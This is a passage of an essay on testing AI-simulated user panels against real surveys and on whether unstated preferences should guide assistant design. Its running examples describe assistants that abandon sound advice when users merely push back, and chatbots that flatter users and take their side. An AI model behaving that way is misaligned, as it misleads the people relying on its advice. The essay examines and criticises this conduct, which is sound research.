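Before collecting any answers, the researchers publish the candidate preferences, their exact wording and the results that would count as confirmation. This step, called preregistration, matters because panels can produce so many candidates. If real people hold none of 100 candidate preferences, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about five will pass, and a report on those five alone would look like a success.

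The researchers then randomly divide ordinary users of AI assistants into three groups. The first group answers an open question, such as what they want from an assistant when they ask it for advice. The share who bring up a candidate is its rate of unprompted mention. This group must not see the candidates first. Pew Research Center warns that respondents are much more likely to mention a topic in an open answer if an earlier question raised it.

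The second group reads each candidate and says whether they want it, don't want it or don't mind. Their answers may be biased because people tend to agree with what they are shown. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes experiments in which some people saw a political claim and others saw its opposite. If wording made no difference, the share accepting the claim would equal the share rejecting its opposite. The first share was about 12 points higher on one online survey platform and about 5 points higher on a better one. Attention-check questions did not fully solve the problem on the worse platform.

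Researchers can measure this tendency by mixing in decoys, which sound as reasonable as the candidates but would give people almost no benefit. One decoy might be that an assistant should state the number of words in each piece of advice. Decoys need a trial run first because they can turn out to be useful. The dented soda can in Hölttä-Otto and Raviselvam's study, for example, was easier to open.

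The third group never hears the candidates described. They use the feature and then decide whether to give something up to keep it.

### An assistant that admits it gave way

Suppose a panel suggests that an assistant should tell users when it has changed its advice only because they pushed back. For example, someone asks whether to resign before finding a new job, and the assistant advises against it. They object without giving a reason, and the assistant then agrees with them. Under the panel's suggestion, it would add that nothing they said had weakened the case for staying.

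The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers recruit 1,200 people and put 400 in each group. In the first group, 12 people (3%) mention anything like the candidate. In the second, 78% say they want it, but 35% also say they want the average decoy. A simple correction is:

adjusted endorsement = (E − D) ÷ (1 − D)

E is the share of people who endorse the candidate, here 78%, and D is the share who endorse the average decoy, here 35%. The estimated share who really want the feature is (E − D) ÷ (1 − D), which is (0.78 − 0.35) ÷ 0.65, or 66%. The estimate assumes that nobody really wants the decoys, and that people who don't want the feature accept it as readily as they accept a decoy.

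People in the third group spend a week with two versions of an assistant, labelled A and B. For half of them, B admits when it has given way, and for the other half, it counts its words. They then choose a version to keep for a month, and B costs them £1 of their £10 fee. Of the first half, 48% pay for B, compared with 15% of the second. With 200 people in each half, the true difference is probably between 24 and 42 percentage points. A month later, 42% of the first half pay again.

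This candidate passes, but it could easily have failed. If 40% of the first group had mentioned it, the preference would not have been latent. If only 17% had paid for it, barely more than the share who paid for word counts, it would be something people approve of but don't want enough to pay for. The second result was a real possibility, because people ask for truth but often choose chatbots that agree with them, and few will enjoy reading that they won an argument by insisting.

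Using version B for a week could also create the preference for it, but the test would still show that people who try the feature want it and keep wanting it.

### Scoring the panel against its rivals

One success says little about a panel that made 40 suggestions. Three measures give a fuller picture:

- confirmation rate = candidates confirmed ÷ candidates tested
- recovery rate = lead users' confirmed findings that the panel also produced ÷ all the lead users' confirmed findings
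- latency gap = share who endorse a candidate − share who mention it unprompted

In the example, the latency gap is 78 − 3, or 75 points. Nobody mentions word counts either, so the decoys have a gap of about 35 points, and only a gap well above that is evidence of a real preference.

Neither of the first two measures is enough alone, because a panel could raise its confirmation rate by suggesting only a few preferences that people are likely to confirm, or its recovery rate by suggesting hundreds at random. Measuring recovery also requires interviews with human lead users.

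The panel needs other competitors too. Designers could write a list without interviewing anyone. A language model could write one in reply to a single plain prompt, asking what people want from an assistant but would not think to say. Someone then rewrites every candidate in the same style and shuffles them, so that the people rating them can't tell which source each came from. The results might look like this (again, the numbers are invented):

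| Source of 40 candidates | Confirmed | Confirmation rate | Lead users' confirmed findings recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lead users | 16 | 40% | all 16, by definition |
| Designers | 10 | 25% | 5 |
| Simulated panel | 8 | 20% | 4 |
| One plain prompt | 7 | 18% | 4 |

The last row suggests that the personas contributed almost nothing, since the model would have produced a similar list without them. A developer who saw only the panel's row might miss this and be pleased with eight confirmed preferences.

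However, forty candidates per source are too few to detect small differences. To reliably distinguish a confirmation rate of 20% from one of 30%, researchers would need about 300 candidates from each source. They could afford to collect ratings for that many, because each person can rate a couple of dozen. They could not afford to test them all with choices that require people to give something up, so they would have to use those choices on a random sample of each source's candidates.

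### Preferences that people hide

This test works badly for preferences that embarrass people. *Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' use of AI. KQED, an American public broadcaster, reports a 30-point gap between the two answers and notes that students may be understating their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both.

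A list experiment could help separate these explanations. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) illustrates the method with a survey about Kenya's 2007 election. One group heard four harmless statements, such as that politicians had put up posters in their area. Another group heard the same four plus a fifth, that they had received money from a party or politician. Respondents in both groups said only how many statements applied to them, not which ones.

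share who hold the sensitive item = average count with it − average count without it

The averages were about 1.93 and 1.73, so roughly 20% had received money. For a third group, the fifth statement was that they had voted for someone because of the money, and the same subtraction gives 23%. The true share who did so can't be higher than the share who received money, so the difference between these estimates must be noise or error. Blair and colleagues find that, when asked directly, people admitted taking money about as often as the list estimate suggested, but admitted much less often that it had swayed their vote.

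Researchers could show students a list of things an assistant might do, such as correcting their spelling, and ask only how many they want. Half the students would see an extra item, writing whole essays for them to hand in as their own. *Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies list experiments to language models, sets out two assumptions behind the method. Adding the sensitive item must not change how people answer the others, and people must report their totals honestly. The list should also mix common and rare items, because a student who wants everything on it reveals every answer by reporting the total.

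This privacy makes the estimate less precise, because only half the sample hears the sensitive item and the harmless items add noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. On their typical figures, a list experiment with 338 students would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive item in only one of them, halves the variance but still leaves the method far less precise than a direct question.

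Blair and colleagues also compared three decades of list experiments with direct questions and found that concealment usually shifted results by less than 10 percentage points. With 1,000 respondents, a direct question gives the better estimate unless concealment shifts the answer by more than about 5.5 points. Researchers should therefore save list experiments for preferences that people are afraid to reveal to someone, as students may be with their university. Few people have a reason to hide that they want an assistant to admit it gave in.

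### Correcting a simulated average with real answers

Once researchers have some real answers, they can combine them with a panel's. Prediction-powered inference is a way to do this without inheriting the panel's bias. With its terms rearranged, the formula is:

estimate = H + λ(P − C)

H is the average answer of the real people in the survey. P is the average simulated answer for a much larger group from the same population, and C is the average simulated answer for the people in the survey. The weight λ controls how much the simulation counts, and is 1 in the basic version.

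Suppose a developer simulates 10,000 users, and 90% of them want an assistant to admit when it gives way. The developer asks 400 real users, chosen at random, and 58% want it. Among the simulated copies of those 400 users, 88% want it. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 58 + (90 − 88), or 60%.

The panel was about 30 points too high, but that error appears in both P and C, so it cancels out. This leaves the model's estimate that the 400 people surveyed are 2 points less keen than users in general, and the formula adjusts for that small sampling error.

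How much this helps depends on how well the model tells people apart. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give a rule for well-scaled predictions and a very large simulated group:

effective sample size ≈ n ÷ (1 − R²)

Here n is the number of real people, and R² is the share of the variation in their answers that the predictions explain. The digital twins in Peng and colleagues' mega-study had an average correlation of 0.2 with people's answers, which makes R² about 0.04. With that R², adding the simulation would make 400 real answers as informative as about 417 real answers without it.

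The gains in practice are also small. Across 83 questions from two large American surveys, Wei and Zhu found that language models' predictions increased the effective sample size for estimating averages by at most 2.6% for health questions and 2.8% for opinion questions. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier surveys increased it by 12.2% and 7.5%, but they need earlier answers to train on, and a new question about AI has none. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini predicted people's answers about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 answers. However, health depends heavily on age and income, and there is little reason to expect similar accuracy for a preference about how an assistant changes its mind.

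Giving the simulation too much weight can make the estimate worse. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) simulated answers to three survey questions, on diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court, using small models such as GPT-4o mini. Without correction, its four methods missed the true average by between 35% and 86%. With 100 real answers and the best choice of λ, the weight given to the simulation, the errors fell to between 3% and 5%. With λ fixed at 1, the estimates were so noisy that the 100 real answers alone would have given better ones.

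The errors were small mostly because of the answers from those 100 people, whose average would have been unbiased without any model. Krsteski and colleagues usefully recommend that, when the number of real answers is fixed, most of them be used for correction rather than for training the model. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to divide a limited human sample among several questions before a survey begins.

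None of this works if the wrong people answer. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, distinguish a panel with the wrong mix of people from one that has the right mix but gets their answers wrong. A developer can correct for too many young city dwellers by giving them less weight, but if the panel exaggerates what young city dwellers want, only answers from real people can correct the error.

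Tigre and Souto give rules for when a developer should trust a panel, correct it or abandon it. Their correction method requires a record of everyone the developer invited, including those who did not reply. It fails when whether people reply depends on the answers they would have given. In simulations of that case, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contained it at most 0.2% of the time. The correction could fail this way in a survey about AI assistants if people who dislike the assistants delete the invitation.

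### Choosing what to test first

A panel may be more useful before the survey, when a developer has 200 candidates and can afford to test only 20. The best evidence for this use comes from *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026), which used an annual survey of Baltimore City and the surrounding county. GPT-4.1 simulated each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025, using their demographics and their answers to 258 questions. The simulated residents then answered 22 questions that were new to the 2026 survey, on subjects such as local businesses, moving house and transport.

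The researchers registered the predictions in July 2026, before any of the 1,161 real respondents had answered, so the model could not have memorised the results. They then calculated the rank correlation between the simulated and real answers, where 1 means the questions fall in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. To see how high a score was possible, they also split the real respondents into random halves and compared the two halves.

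| Questions ranked by | Simulated and real residents | Two halves of the real residents |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| How much answers vary | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

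The simulation was good at predicting which questions would get high answers and which would get low ones. Two simple statistical methods based on the 2025 answers scored only 0.22 and 0.19. With only 22 questions, the simulation's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.90. But the measured correlation rose to 0.80 on the 12 questions that were new or used a new scale, which suggests that the model was not just recalling earlier surveys.

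The low score for ideology is less serious than it looks, because conservatives and liberals barely differed on questions about windows and buses, and so even the two halves of the real sample gave different orders. The score for variation is more of a problem, because real people's answers gave a very clear order and the model reproduced little of it. A developer could use such a panel to guess which wishes are popular, but not which ones people disagree about.

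The percentages were often badly wrong. For example, 85% of simulated residents walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones. Simulated residents also knew too much. Only 4% said they knew nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, compared with 56% of real residents. A panel is therefore a poor substitute for the group that answers the open question, because that group is meant to show what does not occur to people.

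It is uncertain how far the main result extends to preferences about AI. The simulation ranked questions about behaviour and experience better (0.85) than questions about attitudes (0.63). Few developers have 258 answers from each of their users. Bafna and colleagues note that similar candidates may be harder to rank, which is a concern when one model wrote them all and made each sound appealing. They did not test whether people who used the rankings would choose better questions.

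A developer can check for some failures with almost no human data. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two tests. The first checks whether the simulated averages are arithmetically consistent. If simulated men rate a claim's harmfulness at 2 out of 6 and simulated women at 4, the simulated average for people in general can't be 5. The second checks whether the answers match what anyone would expect, such as no difference between men and women over whether "a circle is round" is a harmful claim, and a clear difference on claims about abortion.

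None of the nine models they tested passed both tests. The overall rating fell between the two groups' ratings for at least 80% of claims in only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. GPT-4 produced no difference between men and women on the harmless claims, but it also produced almost none on abortion, while GPT-4.1 produced a difference on both. A panel that passes could still be wrong, but a developer whose panel fails can skip the cost of a survey.

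A panel that passes these checks also has to be checked again if its developer changes the model or the subject. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, advise against assuming that a model that does well at one task will do well at another, or will still do well later.

### Starting from real people

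Another option is to have the language model interview real people about their needs, as it did for Park and colleagues' digital twins. Rothschild and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,200 participants in which a model's follow-up questions made answers more specific and detailed. In another study, with 399 people, AI interviewers did worse than humans on sensitive questions. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), however, reports that most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing subjects such as crime and money with an AI as with a person. But comfortable respondents may still not answer honestly, and only six people in the paper's second survey preferred the AI.

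An interviewer that writes its own questions can also suggest preferences to participants. If it asks whether they would like to know when the assistant has given in, their agreement does not count as an unprompted mention. Researchers can keep the transcripts and count only the wishes that participants raised before the interviewer did.

People also tend to ask for solutions instead of describing what they need. Someone might ask for an undo button when the real problem is that they can't tell what an AI agent has changed. *Formalizing Semi-Structured Interviews for Design Requirement Discovery* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI interviewer built to get past such requests. Separate parts of the system handle planning, interpreting answers, steering the conversation and talking to the user. In trials with simulated users and academic researchers, it kept to the interview's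 structure and clarified vague answers better than a single model did, but Zhong and colleagues say it needs careful calibration before wider use.

A model can also look for unstated needs in existing interviews. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* describes a system called LENS, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and analysed 12 interviews of about an hour each at a cybersecurity company. It first listed what people had asked for, then used a description of the company's software to infer what else might help them. In one interview, someone wanted information on analysts' performance in one place. LENS inferred that software could also transcribe analysts' calls and check their quality, which managers did by hand for two hours per analyst each month.

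Two experts at the company rated 104 of these inferred needs. They judged that similar shares would save time, 73% and 77%, but often disagreed about which ones. Their agreement score was 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One expert expected large time savings from 57% of the needs and the other from 27%.

Unlike a simulated panel, LENS provides the passage that prompted each idea, so a designer can read what the person said and decide whether the inference is fair. This check matters because, when LENS listed explicit requests, its most common mistake was to treat a mention of manual work as a wish to automate it, and inferring a latent need often requires the same leap.

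The 75% is not a confirmation rate, however, mainly because the experts judged whether an idea would save time, not whether the people interviewed wanted it. Managers may well want software that screens every call, but the analysts on those calls may not, and the company could have found out by asking both. The experts also had no list from a human analyst to compare with, and they saw no decoys, so nobody knows how many useless but sensible-sounding ideas they would have approved.

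## Whether unstated or simulated preferences should guide AI design

Suppose an unstated preference passes every test of whether it exists. People pay for it when they can, and pay again a month later. A developer might still have no good reason to act on it, because people can reliably choose things that are bad for them. Whether the preference should shape an AI system is an ethical question, which empirical evidence that it exists does not settle.

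### Why an unstated preference might count

The simplest reason to act on people's preferences is that people are better off when they get what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* traces the current popularity of this view to welfare economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and turned to preferences, which people reveal through their choices. If this view is right, a preference shouldn't be ignored just because it is unstated, since people can benefit from getting what they want even if they never told anyone they wanted it.

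But people often want things by mistake. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body, history and surroundings and reasons perfectly. Railton holds that what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want him to want in his actual situation, which is plenty of clear fluids. What Lonnie-Plus wants for himself may differ, because he has no use for more information, for example, and Lonnie does.

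Clear fluids would be good for Lonnie, but he has no latent preference for them, because he might refuse them if someone offered. Railton holds that drinking them is in Lonnie's interest if a better-informed Lonnie would endorse it. This standard lets a developer correct users' mistakes, but it also lets a developer overrule users and claim to be serving them.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends a less demanding view, which he associates with the philosopher James Griffin. This view counts preferences that people can form from accurate information and careful judgement, without requiring them to know everything.

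Even an informed wish may have nothing to do with the life of the person who has it. Griffin (1998), in *‘Wellbeing’, ‘welfare’, ‘utility’ and ‘quality of life’*, gives the example of wanting our successors in the twenty-fifth century to flourish. Many wishes about AI are similar. If a retired person wants hiring software to treat applicants fairly, a developer has good reason to listen because of fairness to the applicants, not because the retired person would benefit.

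### Who decides what counts as informed

To find out what users would prefer if they were better informed, someone has to choose the information. Suppose a developer wants to know whether users would still like a flattering chatbot if they understood its effects. She could cite the experiment in which a chatbot's help made people less likely to find a hidden rule, or the one in which it made their answers slightly more accurate. Both findings are real, and a developer who wants to keep the flattery can mention only the second.

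Telling people everything is impossible and might not help. Fumagalli quotes critics who call the idea of complete information "inescapably normative", because nobody can say what it includes without judging what matters. Others object that people might not accept advice from fully informed versions of themselves, who would be too different from them. Railton himself concedes in a footnote that giving people information can change what they want, and that even asking about preferences tends to affect the answers. He treats this as a measurement problem, not as evidence that people have no real interests.

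Fumagalli replies that information comes in degrees, and that people may need more of it for some choices than for others. This is sensible for AI. A person choosing between long and short answers needs to see a few of each, while a person deciding whether an agent may spend their money needs to know how often it makes mistakes. But the developer usually decides how much information is enough, so the objection about who decides still applies.

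Another objection is that people may gain nothing from having a merely hypothetical wish satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that giving someone what they would want if informed, but don't want now, satisfies no actual desire. If it benefits them, it must do so for some other reason. Murphy (1999) also argues against counting the desires people would have under full information. A developer can largely avoid this problem by informing people before letting them choose, because they then actually have the desire.

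### Wants that have shrunk to fit

Information helps less when people have adjusted their wants to poor conditions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) credits this concern to the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argued that preferences adapt to what is available.

A confirmation test can miss a latent preference when people have stopped expecting it to be met. For example, a man with a strong accent whose voice assistants have misheard him for ten years may now speak to them in three-word commands and say he wants nothing more. He would probably say the same next month, and he might refuse to pay for a version that promises conversation. The test would find no latent preference for being understood, even though he would still like to be.

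A person might change their mind after using a better assistant, but some preferences shaped by circumstances persist even when the person knows all the facts. Ibrahim and colleagues found that weeks with an agreeable chatbot can weaken a person's wish to confide in friends and family. That person could read the study, agree that it describes them, and still prefer the chatbot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when preferences adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, the new ones are no more informed or rational than the old.

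AI developers face an awkward version of this problem because their own products can shape people's preferences. A company could accustom people to flattery, survey them, and truthfully report that they want it. Yet products also change people's tastes in harmless ways, as when a music service introduces someone to jazz. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

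A simulated panel could reduce or reinforce the low expectations of people whom voice assistants often misunderstand. A simulated man with a strong accent may expect little because the model learned from people who had given up on voice assistants. But a developer could also simulate people whom the assistants have always understood, ask what they use them for, and offer those uses to real people with strong accents.

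### Enjoying flattery and asking for candour

Suppose Maya discusses her quarrels with her sister with an AI assistant. She says she wants candour, but she enjoys the version of the assistant that takes her side and keeps choosing it.

Counting Maya's satisfied desires favours flattery, since she enjoys dozens of flattering replies a week and has only one general wish for candour. The philosopher Derek Parfit's objection to this kind of counting, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, involves a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning. Taking it would add a satisfied desire to each day, but that is hardly a reason to start. One solution is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole. Maya's wish for candour may be one of these, if she wants to be someone who can hear that she is wrong. Unlike the drug, though, flattery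 is pleasant, so her choices should still be given some weight.

*Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?* (Heathwood, 2019) distinguishes being disposed to go after something from being genuinely attracted to it. If Maya opened the flattering version only out of habit, her choices would be weak evidence of what is good for her. But she likes it, so the distinction alone does not show that the candid version is better for her. What she likes about it matters more. If she believes the agreeable chatbot is an impartial judge, as some participants in the flattery experiments did, then she is attracted to a fair verdict, which she is not getting.

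On Railton's account, the question is what a fully informed Maya would want for the actual Maya. The informed Maya would know how the quarrel looked to the sister, and would probably want the actual Maya to hear about it. But she would also know how badly the actual Maya takes criticism, just as Lonnie-Plus knows how much Lonnie dislikes clear fluids, so she might want the assistant to wait until the next morning.

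No developer knows all this, but a developer can tell Maya that one version tends to take her side, and let her choose again. Until she does, candour is the better default, because she knew what she was asking for when she asked for candour, and may not know that she has been choosing flattery. If she understands the difference and still picks flattery, any reason to refuse would have to come from something other than her preferences, such as the effect on her sister.

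### What is lost when nobody takes part

A digital twin might seem a practical substitute for Lonnie-Plus. A developer could build a twin of Lonnie, give it the relevant facts, and ask what he should want. The Collective Intelligence Project has proposed something similar. In its example, a state plans to phase out petrol vehicles, and each citizen's AI agent receives a forecast of how the plan would affect that citizen's finances, air and health. Legislators could then see on what conditions people would accept the plan. The organisation calls this making "latent preferences legible".

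However, clear fluids are in Lonnie's interest because of facts about Lonnie, and Railton is explicit that the advisor's opinion does not make this so. A twin's opinion is therefore only evidence of Lonnie's interests, and a twin can lack the relevant facts. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated, so he would not mention it in an interview, and a twin built from that interview would probably ask for milk.

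In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) object to simulated participants, even accurate ones. They reviewed 13 papers and three commercial products that propose or test replacing human participants with AI. Speed or scale was a motive in 14 of the 16, lower cost in eight, more diverse data in eight, and protecting people from harm in six, for example in research on what to say to someone who is suicidal. Agnew and colleagues take these aims seriously and accept that better models may fix many technical faults, such as invented facts and out-of-date attitudes. But they argue that replacing people conflicts with three purposes of involving them.

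Representation means making people's interests present in a project and responding when those interests change. Inclusion means giving people some power over the project. Real participants can withhold their data, complain, leave, or report a researcher who mistreats them, but a simulated participant does none of these things on their behalf.

The remaining purpose is understanding. When someone rates two web pages, the researcher can interpret the rating by imagining being in that person's place. Agnew and colleagues contrast this with an alien that wanders into the laboratory, nudges the mouse and registers a 2 on a seven-point scale. The researcher could not tell whether the alien prefers the first page or has preferences at all. Agnew and colleagues accept that a language model is less foreign than the alien because it learned from human writing, but they think a researcher can imagine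 being in its place only to a very limited extent.

The argument about inclusion is the strongest because even a panel that predicted every answer perfectly would leave the decisions to the developer. Representation depends more on accuracy than Agnew and colleagues allow, since a panel that researchers keep checking against real people could respond to changes in what those people want. The argument about understanding also weakens if researchers check the results. Even though meteorologists cannot imagine being a weather model, they can test one by counting how often it rains when the model predicts rain.

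Agnew and colleagues could also be comparing panels with unusually good human research. A person paid a pound to choose between two buttons, for example, has little power over the product. They can still write in the comment box that both are confusing, and the developer then has to decide whether to ignore the comment.

### A panel that only proposes questions

One reply to Agnew and colleagues is that a simulated panel can suggest preferences for real people to accept or reject, without replacing those people. This is compatible with *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024), which argues that models can complement human participants but cannot replace them.

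This answers much of the objection, because real people now have a veto. But whoever writes the list also shapes the result. Suppose users have ten strong wishes about an assistant and the panel raises six of them. Real people confirm all six, so the developer reports a perfect confirmation rate. The other four never reach a survey, and nothing in the results shows that they are missing. The omissions are also unlikely to be random, because simulated users tend to leave out dislikes and refusals. The missing wishes may therefore include those the developer would lose most by granting, such as not having the feature at all.

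Agnew and colleagues suggest the opposite order, in which participants first help set the agenda and then supervise their simulated substitutes, with the power to object. They think simulation might become acceptable under those conditions.

Taiwan sought public input before using language models to help address a related problem, fake investment advertisements that use deepfakes of famous people. According to *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, the organisers sent 200,000 text messages and let anyone help set the agenda through Polis, an online tool for collecting opinions. A representative group of 447 citizens then discussed the issue at 44 virtual tables, while language models transcribed the discussions and combined the proposals.

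An open agenda has gaps too, and can't easily collect latent preferences. The organisers chose the subject, and people who answer a text message from the government may differ from those who delete it. In most companies, the alternative to a panel's list is one written by a product manager, which may be just as narrow. The best use of a panel is therefore to add to a list that real people started. Developers could reserve half the questions in a survey for wishes that people raised themselves, and let respondents add others for the next group to rate.

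### Would a perfect copy amount to consent?

The Collective Intelligence Project hopes that AI agents will eventually negotiate and deliberate for people, and has proposed a "Volitional Turing Test" for them. In the original Turing test, a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a human's. In this version, the judge is the person the agent represents, and the agent passes if that person cannot distinguish its decisions from the ones they would have made.

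The test is easier to pass than it sounds, because an agent could pass by making decisions that you would accept afterwards, even if you would have decided differently. *Aligning to Illusions* reports that people can fail to notice when someone swaps their choices. A fairer version would have you record your decisions before seeing the agent's. Rare choices would still be a problem, because an agent could match you on 990 of 1,000 decisions and be wrong about the only ten that mattered.

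Even if a simulated panel predicted people's preferences perfectly, its predictions would not amount to consent, because consent is something a person does. Suppose your neighbour correctly predicts that you would lend her your car and takes it without asking. You have not given permission, and you have lost the chance to refuse, even for no reason.

A representative can also have the authority to act for you without accurately predicting what you would choose. If you appoint a lawyer to settle a dispute, the settlement can bind you even if you would have held out for more. The Collective Intelligence Project distinguishes accuracy from authority. It calls a faithful copy "a prerequisite to delegating authority", so the person still has to delegate it, and it says an agent must know when to stop and ask.

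Usually, nobody has authorised a simulated panel to answer for them. A panel built from demographics represents no one in particular, so nobody could have agreed to its answers. A digital twin is modelled on a specific person, but someone who agreed to an interview has not necessarily agreed to let a twin answer questions about products for years. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* argues that individuals, not companies, should be the main stewards of the personal data behind such copies. That would at least mean that people could find out what their twin is being asked and withdraw the twin.

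Passing the test could also conflict with the person's interests. An agent that chose exactly as Lonnie does would order the milk, and Maya's would pick the flattering assistant. An agent that ordered water because it was better for Lonnie would fail. A developer has to decide whether an agent should copy its user or advise them, and a fidelity score measures only how well it copies.

### Preferences as evidence

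Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI developers are wrong to aim at satisfying preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from their values, reasons and social norms, so a preference is useful evidence about those things but a poor target in itself. In their view, an AI system should instead meet the standards that suit its role, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards for a good assistant.

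They illustrate the difference with a survey about copyright. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. That is a fair measure of what users would enjoy, but it leaves out what the writers are owed, and many of the same users might oppose the feature if asked whether it was right.

The developer would then ask whether a good assistant flatters people, and Maya's preferences would be only part of the answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant respects the values behind a person's requests, lets those values change without manipulating them, and respects other people. Maya's assistant would therefore have to be fair to a sister who never uses it.

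Whether design should follow people's preferences or the assistant's role also affects what a confirmation test can justify. Suppose 48% of people would pay for an assistant that admits when it has given way under pressure. A developer guided by preferences might offer the feature as an option, but if honesty is part of an assistant's role, everyone should have it, including the 52% who would not pay. A list experiment might also show that most students want an assistant to write whole essays for them. That decision also affects teachers and students who write their own essays, and a survey of users leaves them out.

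Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that preferences can be an adequate target for AI in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can readily weigh cost against quality. A simulated panel followed by a confirmation test suits similar choices, such as how long an answer should be, where a mistake mainly affects the user and is easy to undo.

Negotiated standards have some of the same difficulties. People can be as vague or inconsistent about what a good assistant does as about what they want, and someone still has to decide who takes part. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that agreeing on norms is likely to be far easier than agreeing on how to rank everyone's preferences, but they don't test this directly.

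They also allow that an AI system could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to, partly because real negotiations are slow and never cover every case. A developer could easily take this as permission to simulate the negotiation. Filling a small gap in a real agreement this way seems reasonable if the people concerned can see the result and overturn it, but simulating the whole agreement would fail for the same reason as in the example of the neighbour with the car. A panel of simulated teachers and students could still help before a real meeting by listing objections that each side might raise. The real teachers and students could then decide which of these objections they hold.
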